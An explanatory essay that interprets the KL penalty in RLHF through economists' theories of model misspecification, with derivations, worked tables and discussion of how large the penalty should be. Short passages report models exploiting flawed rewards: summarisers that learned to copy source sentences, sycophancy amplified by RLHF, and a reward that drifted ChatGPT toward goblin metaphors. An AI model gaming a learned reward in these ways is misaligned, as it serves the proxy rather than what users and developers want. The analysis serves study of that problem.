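# The KL penalty in AI alignment as fear of a misspecified reward model

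## What does the KL penalty do in training from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly.

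In the last step, training usually raises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use this penalty in 2026. One common justification is that the reward model is only reliable near the data it was trained on. This resembles the caution of a decision-maker who distrusts her own model of the world. Economists led by Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent have a theory of such caution, with methods for deciding how much of it is reasonable. The question is whether a developer can use their theory to decide how large the penalty should be.

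### From comparisons to a reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked paid labellers which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, and gathered 64,832 such choices. A practical reason to ask for choices instead of scores is that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

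To get numbers out of choices, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y) and assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, judges are equally likely to pick either. They pick the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The result is the learned reward, r̂. The true reward, r*, is the score that would reflect what people want.

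The formula depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a single prompt changes no predicted choice. Comparisons therefore fix r̂ only up to a constant for each prompt, and scores of 3 on one question and 1 on another are no evidence about which question got the better answer. Developers set the constant by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

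Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model need only rank responses correctly. That is enough for picking the best response in a batch, but KL-penalised training also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, because it trades reward against KL divergence at a fixed rate. Stretching the reward scale can therefore change the result of training even when the ranking stays the same.

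### Measuring the distance from the start

The model in training is the policy, π, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The starting model is the reference policy, π_ref. The KL divergence between them is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities, with the expectation taken under the policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A policy that gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.2 log(1/3) + 0.3 log 1 + 0.5 log 5 = 0.59 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.50, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The only positive term in the first sum comes from C, which is rare under the reference policy but common under the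 new one. If the reference policy gave C zero probability, the divergence would be infinite.

Real responses have many words, and the log-ratios of those words add up. Ziegler and colleagues trained some of their models to a divergence of 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). At 10 nats, a typical response is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference policy.

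### The objective and its optimum

Training seeks the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β, the policy penalty, is the price of a nat in units of reward. The best policy has a closed form, and the derivation is short. For a given prompt, let Z = E_ref[exp(r̂/β)], the average of the exponentiated reward over the reference policy's responses, and define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z.

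Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂ = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Put this in place of r̂ in the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π* is the optimal policy, and the objective's value at π* is β log E_ref[exp(r̂/β)]. Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt multiplies the numerator of π* and Z by the same factor, which cancels. So this constant, which comparisons cannot determine, has no effect on the optimal policy.

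Give A, B and C learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The optimum then depends on the penalty as follows.

| β | π* for A, B, C | Expected learned reward | KL (nats) | Value of objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44, 0.36, 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| near 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

A very large β keeps the policy at the reference policy, with an expected reward of 0.5. As β falls, probability moves to the top-scoring response. In between, each β of extra reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by e. The optimal policy only reweights the reference policy's responses so, as *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes, it gives no probability to responses that the reference policy rules out.

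The formula also shows that the usual penalties are weak in theory. In one summarisation task, Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.03, having scaled the reward to a standard deviation of 1 over the starting model's outputs. One standard deviation of extra reward then multiplies a response's odds by e³³, more than a hundred trillion. On a simpler task, where they could estimate the optimum, their policies fell well short of it after the usual amount of training. Stopping early therefore also limited how far the policies moved from the starting model, and that distance can't be inferred from β alone.

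Fear of a wrong reward is not the only reason given for the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues say it also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and keeps outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, rest their whole case on the first of these. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect, because a language model should produce varied text. They treat π_ref as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and π* as the Bayesian posterior. Part of any chosen β may therefore be there to preserve variety and fluency, and a theory of reward error has to account only for the rest.

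### Three ways for the reward to be wrong

Stiennon and colleagues say their reward model was imperfect because it had limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries. More data would affect these two problems differently.

Sampling noise is larger when there are fewer comparisons. If the true gap between two responses is 1 and a hundred people compare them, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.23. With ten thousand people, the standard error falls to 0.023. Individual labels can be very noisy (researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons), but the noise averages out over many labels.

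A reward model that cannot express the true reward is a worse problem. The cause may be the network or the Bradley–Terry assumption, which *From Approximation to Emergence* treats as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. Suppose 70% of judges prefer response A by one unit of reward and 30% prefer B by five. If the true reward is the average over judges, B is ahead by 0.8. Yet A wins 51% of the comparisons, so a reward model will put A slightly ahead no matter how many comparisons it is fitted to. Judges may also use a shortcut that has little to do with quality, in which case more labels only make the estimate of that shortcut more precise.

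The remaining problem is coverage, meaning how far the reward model's training data include the kinds of response that the trained policy produces. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that the average reward error under the trained policy is at most the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution, multiplied by a coefficient C. If the prompts are the same and the training responses come from π_ref, C² is the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference policy's responses. In the three-response example, C is 1.3 at β = 1, 2.1 at β = 0.5 and 3.2 as β approaches zero, so if the error on the training data is 0.2, the error under the trained policy could be as high as 0.27, 0.43 or 0.63 respectively.

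Those figures are mild because the example is tiny. In general, C is at least e^(KL/2), by Jensen's inequality, which is 148 at 10 nats. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Tang and colleagues assume, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the data then allows an average error larger than the whole range. So at the divergences used in practice, accuracy on the original data guarantees almost nothing about accuracy on the policy's outputs. This is a worst case, and a reward model may generalise far better. Developers can also collect new comparisons from the current policy and refit the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their summarisers, so that the data covers what the policy now produces.

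More data of the same kind reliably fixes only the sampling noise, and the error that remains is reward misspecification. The three problems are also hard to tell apart in a finished reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was biased towards longer summaries, but we can't tell from these percentages which of the three problems caused the bias.

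### A summariser that learned to copy

The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 show how a policy responds to such errors. With 60,000 human labels and a KL penalty, the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones in 96% of Reddit cases and 84% of news cases, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries, by 55 to 45 on Reddit posts and 60 to 40 on news.

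The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking for copying is quick, so labellers who relied on that check could work fast. The habit had some value, since the researchers found that 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model were accurate, against 19 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. But they had wanted the reward model to learn a different notion of quality.

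The penalty did not stop the copying because copying increased it only slightly. Before training, the starting model already opened about one news summary in ten with the article's first three words; after training, the figure was 78%. Going from one in ten to every summary would add log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the KL divergence if nothing else about the responses changed. At the β of 0.1 used for news, that is a penalty of 0.23 units of reward, less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

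*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, gives the general rule that, at the optimum, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(r̂/β) among the reference policy's responses. The true reward does not appear in this condition. The penalty discourages exploiting errors in the learned reward on responses the reference policy rarely gives, but does little about errors on responses it gives often.

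Reward signals still go wrong in this way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's metaphors gradually came to feature goblins and gremlins more often over several model versions, and traces this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward favoured answers that mentioned the creatures over answers to the same problem that didn't.

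### Choosing β

In practice developers set β by trial. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In other experiments they varied β to reach a target divergence, 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies at a range of penalties and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse even as the predicted preference rose, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Such a search can find a good β for one reward model and task, but it requires new human judgements each time and gives no reason to expect the same value to work elsewhere. The Bayesian reading does not supply a value either, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance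 on such choices.

A developer who raises the KL coefficient from 0.03 to 0.1 requires more than three times as much learned reward for each nat of divergence from the reference policy, as if the reward had become less trustworthy. If the penalty is there because r̂ may be wrong, what belief about how wrong it may be, and on which responses, would make one of those values right?

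## What do economists mean by fear of misspecification?

A developer who doubts r̂ but trains against it anyway has no list of the ways it may fail. Expected utility, the standard account of choice in economics, cannot represent that kind of doubt. The decision-maker gives each state of the world a probability, averages the utility of each action's outcomes using those probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. Her choice doesn't depend on how much she trusts the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a few bets where most people's choices do depend on that trust.

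### Ellsberg's urns

Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) reports that most people don't mind which colour they bet on in the unknown urn, so any probability they assign to red there must be one half. Yet most of them strictly prefer to bet on the known urn, where the probability of red is also one half.

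*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) discusses a version of Ellsberg's thought experiment with a single urn of 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportion. In Ellsberg's account, people prefer betting on black to betting on red, but prefer betting on "red or yellow" to betting on "black or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if black is more probable than red, and the second only if red is more probable than black. The choices also break Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the choice between two bets should not depend on what they pay in an event where both pay the same. Here, adding a prize for yellow to both bets reverses the preference.

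In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the max-min rule, which produces both of Ellsberg's choices. The decision-maker holds a set of probability distributions instead of one, and ranks each action by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the prize is worth 10 and the probability of red can be anything from 0 to 2/3, a bet on black is worth 3.33 and a bet on red is worth 0, because there may be no red balls. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth 6.67 and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth only 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls.

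The contents of the urn settle which distributions belong in the set. Most decisions come with no such list.

### A cloud of models around one

Hansen and Sargent contributed a way to build the set from a single model. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) starts with an approximating model and surrounds it with a "cloud" of alternatives that are hard to tell from it with finite data. It then imagines an adversary who responds to each decision by picking the most damaging alternative. The adversary is only a way to calculate a lower bound on how well a decision performs. It comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the machine is a little wrong.

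Fear of misspecification is a different kind of doubt from the bettor's. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* distinguishes three cases. Under risk, the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, as with the 50–50 urn. Under ambiguity, someone has several candidate models and doesn't know how to weight them, as with the unknown urn, where each possible mix is a candidate. Under misspecification, a model's probabilities are flawed in some unknown way. For example, the bettor might worry that nobody shakes the urn between draws, so that no fixed mix would describe a run of results.

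Write p for the approximating model, q for an alternative, and u for the utility that an action yields. A decision-maker with constraint preferences gives the adversary an entropy budget η and ranks actions by

min over q of E_q[u], subject to KL(q‖p) ≤ η.

One with multiplier preferences sets no limit, but charges the adversary θ for each nat of distortion:

min over q of { E_q[u] + θ KL(q‖p) }.

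A small θ means a small penalty for distorting the approximating model p, so it represents a strong fear of misspecification. With an infinite θ, the adversary leaves p unchanged and the rule is ordinary expected utility. Constraint preferences are a case of the max-min rule in which the set contains every model within the budget. In both versions, the adversary can reweight the outcomes in p but can't add new ones, just as a KL-penalised policy can't add responses that have zero probability under the reference policy.

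### The worst-case model

The multiplier problem has a closed form, by nearly the same algebra that gave the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Let M = E_p[exp(−u/θ)], and for each state s define

q*(s) = p(s) exp(−u(s)/θ) / M.

Solving this for u and substituting, as before, gives

E_q[u] + θ KL(q‖p) = θ KL(q‖q*) − θ log M.

The right-hand side is smallest when q = q*. So q* is the worst-case model, and the value of the action is

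−θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)].

Hansen and Sargent call the move from p to q* exponential tilting. If one state's utility is θ lower than another's, the tilt multiplies the odds of the first state relative to the second by e.

Suppose a bet on the unknown urn is worth 1 if won and 0 if lost, and the approximating model gives each colour probability one half.

| θ | Chance of winning in the worst-case model | KL (nats) | Value of the bet |
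|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| near 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

A bettor with θ = 1 considers a bet on the unknown urn no better than a bet on a known urn with 38 winning balls in 100. This is true whichever colour she bets on, because the adversary shifts the probabilities towards the other colour. No single belief about the urn explains both valuations, and Hansen and Sargent warn against treating worst-case probabilities as the decision-maker's actual beliefs.

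The formula is simplest when utility has a normal distribution under p, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying the normal density by exp(−u/θ) and completing the square gives another normal density with the same σ and a mean of μ − σ²/θ. Its divergence from p is σ²/(2θ²) nats, for which the adversary pays σ²/(2θ). That payment offsets half of the fall in the mean, which leaves a value of

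μ − σ²/(2θ).

Suppose a risky project has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and a safer one has a mean of 9.7 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone who trusts the model takes the risky project. For someone who doubts the model, with θ = 4, the worst-case means are 9 and 9.45 respectively and the values are 9.5 and 9.575, so she takes the safer project. She would be indifferent at θ = 5 and would take the risky project at any higher θ.

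Fear of misspecification can favour doing more or doing less, depending on what the policymaker is unsure about. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) reviews worst-case methods in central banking. In one of its models, a policymaker isn't sure whether her instrument raises or lowers the variable she wants to control, and the robust policy is to leave the instrument alone. But in the early applications to monetary policy that it surveys, robust policymakers reacted more strongly to news than confident ones did. So a fear of error doesn't by itself justify staying close to a starting point, whether that is last year's interest rate or a reference policy.

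### Price and budget

Constraint preferences have no penalty weight, but solving the constrained problem introduces one, θ. The adversary minimises E_q[u] + θ(KL(q‖p) − η), with θ raised until the distortion shrinks to η. In the table, a limit of η = 0.11 nats gives the same worst-case model as a penalty weight of θ = 1. The bet is worth 0.27 under the limit and 0.38 under the penalty, because the multiplier version adds the penalty term, θ·KL(q‖p) = 0.11, to expected utility.

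Write V(θ) for the value of the best decision at a price and K(η) for its value at a budget. Hansen and colleagues then link the two by

K(η) = max over θ of [V(θ) − θη] and V(θ) = min over η of [K(η) + θη].

If an action's utility is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its value under a budget of η is μ − σ√(2η), and the corresponding penalty coefficient is θ = σ/√(2η). So fixing θ lowers an action's value in proportion to its variance, whereas fixing η lowers it in proportion to its standard deviation. A budget of 0.125 nats corresponds to θ = 4 for the risky project and θ = 2 for the safer one. If the safer project's mean drops to 9.55, the two methods rank the projects differently. At θ = 4 the risky project has the higher value, 9.50 against 9.43, and at η = 0.125 the safer one does, 9.05 against 9.00.

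The two preferences can therefore be matched within a single decision problem, but a person who keeps η fixed across problems behaves like someone whose θ changes. Developers similarly choose between fixing β and fixing δ. Economists mostly use the multiplier version in applications because, as Strzalecki notes, it is easier to solve.

### Fear or risk aversion?

Ranking actions by −θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)] gives the same order as ranking them by E_p[−exp(−u/θ)]. The second expression is the ordinary expected utility of someone who trusts p completely and has the utility function −exp(−u/θ), which is more sharply curved than u. If u is money, this person has constant absolute risk aversion of 1/θ. As long as all the bets on offer have unknown odds, this risk-averse person makes the same choices as someone who fears that p is wrong, so nobody could tell from their choices which one has that fear.

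Comparing bets on an urn with known odds and an urn with unknown odds can distinguish multiplier preferences from ordinary risk aversion. A person who is merely risk-averse dislikes the two urns equally, while one with multiplier preferences judges the known urn by u and the unknown urn by a more sharply curved function. Strzalecki proposes to measure θ by finding the sure sum a person would accept in place of a bet on each urn. The sum for the known urn is used to estimate the curvature of u, and the sum for the unknown urn is then used to estimate θ. If she values a $100 bet at $50 on the known urn and at $40 on the unknown one, u is linear in money over this range and θ is about $122 per nat. Like β, θ is in units of payoff per nat, so doubling the utility scale requires doubling θ to keep the same preferences.

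All this assumes that the adversary's fee should be relative entropy. In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini described a much larger family, variational preferences, with the value

min over q of { E_q[u] + c(q) },

where c is any convex cost function that meets some mild conditions. If c is zero on a set of models and infinite elsewhere, the result is the max-min rule. If c is θ KL(q‖p), the result is multiplier preferences. The axioms of the family don't say which cost to use.

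Strzalecki found that if the sure-thing principle and a technical continuity condition are added to the axioms for variational preferences, and at least three separate events matter to the decision-maker, only multiplier preferences are left, with expected utility as the case of infinite θ. This is surprising because the principle doesn't mention entropy, but the main steps of the proof are short. In the variational family, adding a constant k to the utility of every state adds k to the value of the action. The sure-thing principle implies that the ranking follows a sum over states, Σ p(s) φ(u(s)), for some increasing function φ. Adding k must never change the ranking, so φ(x + k) must be a stretched and shifted copy of φ(x). Only linear and exponential functions have this property, and the exponential one gives relative entropy.

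Ellsberg's bettors violate the principle that singles out multiplier preferences, but these preferences can still model their caution, depending on what counts as a state. If the states are the colours of the ball drawn, a bettor with multiplier preferences can't make the choices Ellsberg described for the three-colour urn. Suppose instead that the states are the possible contents of the urn, and that she trusts the odds of the draw once the contents are given. Black then has a chance of one third in every state, while red's chance varies, so fear of misspecification lowers the value of the bet on red but not the bet on black. It also lowers the value of "black or yellow", whose chance varies, but not "red or yellow", whose chance is always two thirds. She therefore chooses as Ellsberg predicted. A value of θ means little until someone has said which probabilities are in doubt.

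### Several models, none of them trusted

A government choosing a climate policy may have several climate models but not believe that any of them is exactly right. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) calls these structured models, meaning explicit candidates with some scientific or other substantive motivation. It surrounds them with unstructured models, which serve only to represent the ways the structured ones might be wrong.

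Let P be the set of structured models. In the version of their criterion that uses relative entropy, the adversary pays for the distance to the nearest of them:

min over q of { E_q[u] + θ min over p in P of KL(q‖p) }.

This equals the lowest multiplier value that any structured model gives,

min over p in P of −θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)].

If P contains one model, these are multiplier preferences. If θ is infinite, they reduce to the max-min rule over P. On this account, a max-min decision-maker dislikes not knowing which model in P is right but does not worry that all of them are wrong.

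The two doubts can point to different models. Suppose a hopeful climate model gives a policy a mean utility of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a gloomy one gives it a mean of 9.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The max-min rule goes by the gloomy model and values the policy at 9.2. At θ = 1, the values are 8.0 under the hopeful model and 9.1 under the gloomy one, so now the hopeful model sets the value. Its wide spread gives the adversary more to work with. (With a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, the value under each model is again the mean less a multiple of the variance, and utility need not be normal, though the formula fails for some actions with very widely spread outcomes.)

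Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues justify the criterion by giving the decision-maker two rankings. In the first, she prefers one action to another only if it does better under every structured model, after allowing for each model's possible misspecification. This leaves some actions unranked when the models disagree, but she still has to choose. The second ranking fills these gaps cautiously, favouring a sure outcome over an uncertain action unless the action does better under every model. This caution produces the minimum over P. They also develop less extreme versions, including one that averages over the models with Bayesian weights. Hansen and Sargent allow separate penalty parameters for doubts about the weights and doubts about the models. Setting the two parameters equal makes the problem easier to solve, but they think it is too restrictive for many uses.

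### Objections to planning for the worst

Critics often complain that worst-case rules base decisions on far-fetched models. Barlevy quotes the economist Lars Svensson, who thought that a Bayesian might give the worst-case models a tiny probability, and that under a worst-case rule "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome". Barlevy illustrates this with a hiker who walks a mile into a forest from a straight road, falls asleep, and wakes with no idea which way she came. If she walks a mile in any direction and then follows the circle around her starting point, she will find the road within 7.28 miles. The path with the shortest worst case gets her there within about 6.40 miles. That path is best if she always guesses wrong, but it gives up shortcuts that might usually get her to the road sooner.

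Barlevy replies that if the decision-maker can't assign probabilities to the directions, she has no grounds for calling any of them unlikely. He adds that a plan that is best in the worst case is usually close to best in similar cases. The first reply works less well for Hansen and Sargent, whose decision-maker does have a probability model, even if she distrusts it. She can answer instead that the penalty on distortion keeps the alternatives reasonable. At θ = 4, the worst-case model for the risky project lowers its mean by half a standard deviation, which is not absurd. At θ = 0.4, it lowers the mean by five standard deviations, and Svensson's objection would be reasonable.

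Sims, in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, accepts worst-case calculations as a way to suggest beliefs worth considering, but wants policymakers to inspect those beliefs and discard them if they make no sense. He rejects max-min as a rule for policy because it violates the sure-thing principle. People who apply it separately to each of a series of choices can end up with a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. Strzalecki's theorem largely answers this objection for multiplier preferences, which obey the principle over the states in doubt. Constraint preferences generally don't obey it, so the objection still applies to them.

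Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the three-colour urn to show what can go wrong over time. A bettor can first pay 3 to add a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, she bets on black or red for a prize of 10. Under the max-min rule, her best plan if she doesn't pay is to bet on black, which is worth 3.33 against 0 for red. If she pays, it is to bet on red, which is worth 3.67 against 0.33 for black. So if she keeps to her plan, her choice of colour depends on money she has already spent. If she instead updates each of her distributions on the news that the ball isn't yellow and decides again, she switches from red to black. If she had foreseen this, she would have preferred not to hear the news. They argue that any rule that makes Ellsberg's choices rational has problems of this kind.

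Defenders can accept the examples but deny that they settle the question. Barlevy cites Marciano Siniscalchi, who saw no "fundamental canon of rationality" that obliges everyone to be bothered by them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede in *Rejoinder* that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes a belief reasonable. The objection about changes of plan is also weaker for a developer who picks a penalty once, before training, than for one who keeps collecting comparisons and revising the reward model.

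Al-Najjar and Weinstein also doubt that Ellsberg's choices reveal a taste for caution. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows more about the odds or can influence them, so refusing is a good habit, which people misapply to urns in a laboratory. They cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy in which 95% of the subjects who couldn't combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery avoided unknown odds, while 96% of those who could were indifferent. If they are right, caution makes sense when someone can tamper with the odds but is a mistake with a fair urn. Reward learning somewhat resembles the case with tampering, even without an opponent, because training moves the policy towards whatever responses r̂ overrates.

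Sims also worried that the adversary's choices may not include the errors that matter. The studies of monetary policy he reviewed applied robust methods to the coefficients of convenient linear models, but took for granted the answers to larger questions, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run and whether a central bank could lose control of a deflation. He feared that talk of robustness would draw attention away from these questions. The same problem arises with a reward model if the approximating model leaves out a way the reward model could be wrong, because no finite penalty or limit on divergence will add that error to the adversary's choices.

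The hiker knows that the road touches a circle one mile away, but in most economic applications, as Barlevy points out, the problem itself determines neither the approximating model nor how far the adversary may depart from it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this freedom lets a theory fit almost any behaviour. One remedy Barlevy mentions is to choose η or θ so that the adversary can't use a model that past data would easily reject.

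## Is the KL penalty on the policy a fear of a wrong reward?

To borrow Barlevy's remedy, a developer must know which quantity in reward learning corresponds to η or θ. The obvious candidate, β, is a penalty per nat like θ, but it appears with the opposite sign. Multiplier preferences value an action at −θ log E_p[exp(−u/θ)], while the best policy under a KL penalty has value β log E_ref[exp(r̂/β)], so θ would have to equal −β for the two formulas to match.

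Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The average learned reward is 0.70. With a penalty of 1 per nat, the multiplier formula gives 0.45, which is below the average, and the maximum of the penalised objective is 1.03, which is above it. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, cover both cases with one formula. They call a decision-maker risk-seeking if she applies the optimistic version, which gives the higher value, to something the environment decides, because she treats it as her own choice. In RLHF the developer does choose the policy, so her optimism is not a mistake as long as r̂ is right.

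The KL term in multiplier preferences restrains an adversary who is looking for bad outcomes, whereas in RLHF it restrains the developer, who is looking for good outcomes. Read literally, the penalised objective includes no fear of a wrong reward. It uses r̂ as the true reward and subtracts a penalty for moving the policy away from the reference policy.

### An adversary who edits the reward

The fear appears when the penalty is written in another way. Let Δ be any function of the prompt and response, standing for the amount by which r̂ overrates each response. Write D = E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] and define a policy π_Δ = π_ref exp(Δ/β)/D. Taking logarithms gives

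β KL(π‖π_Δ) = β KL(π‖π_ref) − E_π[Δ] + β log D.

The left-hand side is never negative, and it is zero when π_Δ = π. Therefore

β KL(π‖π_ref) = max over Δ of { E_π[Δ] − β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] }.

Adding a constant to Δ changes nothing inside the braces, so the adversary can always shift Δ until E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] = 1 and the last term disappears. Values below 1 are no help to the adversary. The training objective then becomes

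E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = min over Δ of E_π[r̂ − Δ], subject to E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

On this reading, the adversary sees the policy and subtracts from r̂ whichever permitted error hurts that policy most. The developer picks the policy that does best after the subtraction. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min rule, with a set of reward functions in place of a set of probability models. The penalty on the adversary is the logarithm of an average exponential, and the resulting penalty on the policy is relative entropy. Multiplier preferences reverse these roles, penalizing the adversary by relative entropy and giving the action a value that is the logarithm of an average exponential.

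A performance guarantee follows. If r̂ − r* is one of the permitted errors, then every policy satisfies

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) states this guarantee for penalised policies in general and names learning from human preferences as a natural use. The same algebra shows that errors outside the permitted set lower the floor by at most β log E_ref[exp((r̂ − r*)/β)].

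In the example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Its expected learned reward is 1.35 and its divergence is 0.32 nats, so its floor is 1.03. A policy that always answers C has a higher learned reward, 2.00, but its divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats, so its floor is 0.39. The reference policy has a floor of 0.70.

Now suppose r̂ is right about A and B, but C's true reward is 1. The average of exp(r̂ − r*) over the reference policy is 1.34, so the error is outside the permitted set and the floor drops by log 1.34, to 0.73. The optimal policy's true expected reward is 0.82. If C's true reward is 0, the floor is 0.20 and the optimal policy's true expected reward is 0.29. The reference policy's is 0.30, so training has made the model slightly worse despite the penalty.

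### Which errors does β cover?

An adversary who overrates some responses has to underrate others, because the condition applies to an average over the reference policy's responses. The overrating can be large only for responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If a kind of response has probability q under π_ref, the adversary can overrate it by at most β log(1/q). This limit is 2.3β for a kind that makes up one response in ten, 4.6β for one in a hundred and 13.8β for one in a million.

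Reaching that limit exactly would mean underrating everything else without bound. But the limit also marks where trouble starts in a more ordinary case, where r̂ overrates one kind of response by d and scores the rest correctly. The floor then drops by

β log(1 − q + q exp(d/β)).

This is less than β log 2 as long as d is below β log(1/q). When d is well above β log(1/q), each further unit of error lowers the floor by almost a full unit.

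This partly explains what belief would justify a β of 0.03 or 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so the limits are easy to interpret.

| Share of the reference policy's responses | Limit at β = 0.03 | Limit at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.41 | 1.38 |

These errors are small. An error of half a standard deviation in favour of a kind of response that occurs once in a hundred would lower the floor at β = 0.03 by 0.36. A developer who chose 0.03 purely out of caution would have to think the reward model was very nearly right. The news summarisers that copied are consistent with this, since copying began at about one summary in ten, which puts them in the first row of the table.

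However, the guarantee doesn't depend on the β used in training. It holds for any policy and any coefficient, even if training stopped short of the optimum. For the same finished policy that has moved 10 nats, the developer can calculate a floor 0.3 below its learned reward if she worries about the errors in the 0.03 column, or 1.0 below it if she worries about those in the 0.1 column.

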